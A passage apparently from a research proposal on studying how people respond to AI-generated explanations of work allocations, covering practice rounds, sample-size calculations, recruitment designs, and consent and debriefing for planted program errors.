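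Participants need some practice rounds with feedback to learn that the AI can be wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues gave no feedback in the main rounds, so that people's opinion of the AI wouldn't change as they went along. An allocation study should also withhold feedback in the main rounds, because people who learn early on that the AI got a round wrong may distrust everything after it.

### How many people the study needs

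Suppose the researchers want to detect a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups. If comprehension scores typically vary by 1.5 questions around their average, that is a difference of 0.75 questions. They accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of finding a real one. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.5² ≈ 63

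The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. A small correction for estimating the standard deviation from the data brings the answer to 64.

A study with three groups then needs 192 people who object to their allocation. If 15% of recruits object, the researchers must recruit 192 ÷ 0.15 = 1,280 people. A 15% objection rate is realistic for a mild disappointment, and it explains why so few students rated the explanations in the restaurant and class-project scenarios.

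Comparing all three groups with each other creates three chances of a false finding, and the standard correction for this raises the number of people needed from 64 per group to about 85. The eight groups in the experiment by Silva and colleagues had about 36 people each, so a comparison of any two had only about a 55% chance of detecting a real difference of half a standard deviation. Their finding that explanations didn't change people's acceptance of advice is therefore weaker evidence than one might expect from a study of 286 people.

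A study also needs more people if it measures yes-or-no decisions instead of scores. If each person makes one decision, two groups of 64 could reliably detect a difference of about 24 percentage points, such as 50% against 74%. Detecting a difference between 70% and 80% would take roughly 290 people per group. Ten rounds help because each person contributes a rate instead of a single decision, though ten decisions by one person provide less information than one decision by each of ten people.

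### Two ways to recruit fewer people

One remedy is to give everyone an unfavourable outcome, as in the CMAoE experiments. Another is a within-subjects design, in which each objector rates all three versions. If people's ratings of two versions correlate at 0.5, 34 people are enough to compare them.

| Approach | Objectors needed | Recruits needed |
|---|---|---|
| Separate groups, 15% object | 192 | 1,280 |
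| Separate groups, unfavourable outcomes for all, 90% object | 192 | 214 |
| Within-subjects ratings, 15% object | 34 | 227 |

Forcing bad outcomes changes who is in the study. Most of those 192 people would have accepted an ordinary allocation, and they may respond to explanations differently from people who object to small losses. A terrible outcome can also look like a mistake, which would encourage appeals even in the good rounds.

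A within-subjects design, in which each participant sees several versions of an explanation, suits a study of which version people prefer. It doesn't suit a study of what each version teaches them, because someone who learns from one version how the program works will still know it when tested on the next. Each participant can see both good and bad rounds, however, because nothing in the wording reveals which is which.

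Of the two remedies, unfavourable outcomes suit this study better, but researchers who recruit online may need neither. Vasconcelos and colleagues paid most participants $4 for 20 minutes. At that rate, paying the 1,088 people who don't object for two minutes each would cost about $435. A hospital study can't recruit this way because the hospital doesn't have 1,280 nurses to ask.

### Ethics and debriefing

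The study gives people dull work and, in some rounds, an out-of-date reason for it. The consent form can disclose that the job may be boring, that the teammates are fictional, that the program sometimes uses out-of-date times, and that people will see different amounts of explanation. Participants need to know that the program makes mistakes, or they would have no reason to check it. The researchers only have to conceal which rounds contain mistakes and what the other groups read.

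Participants may appeal more readily when their teammates are fictional, because no real person would have to count the stock instead. But with real teammates, a successful appeal would give one of them this dull job because of an error the researchers planted.

Planting errors in a real shift plan would be much harder to defend, since a nurse could lose a day off for the sake of an experiment. Researchers in a hospital could instead show staff old plans containing mistakes discovered later. The staff would have less at stake, but nobody's current shifts would change.

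The debriefing should take participants through their own rounds, showing which allocations were wrong and which number was out of date. It should also tell people in the placebo group that their explanation gave no real reason. If someone accepted a bad allocation in the round that decides their job, the researchers should tell them before they start counting and give them the job they had asked for. The researchers can't announce this in advance, because participants who knew that a bad allocation would be corrected would have less reason to look for the mistake.
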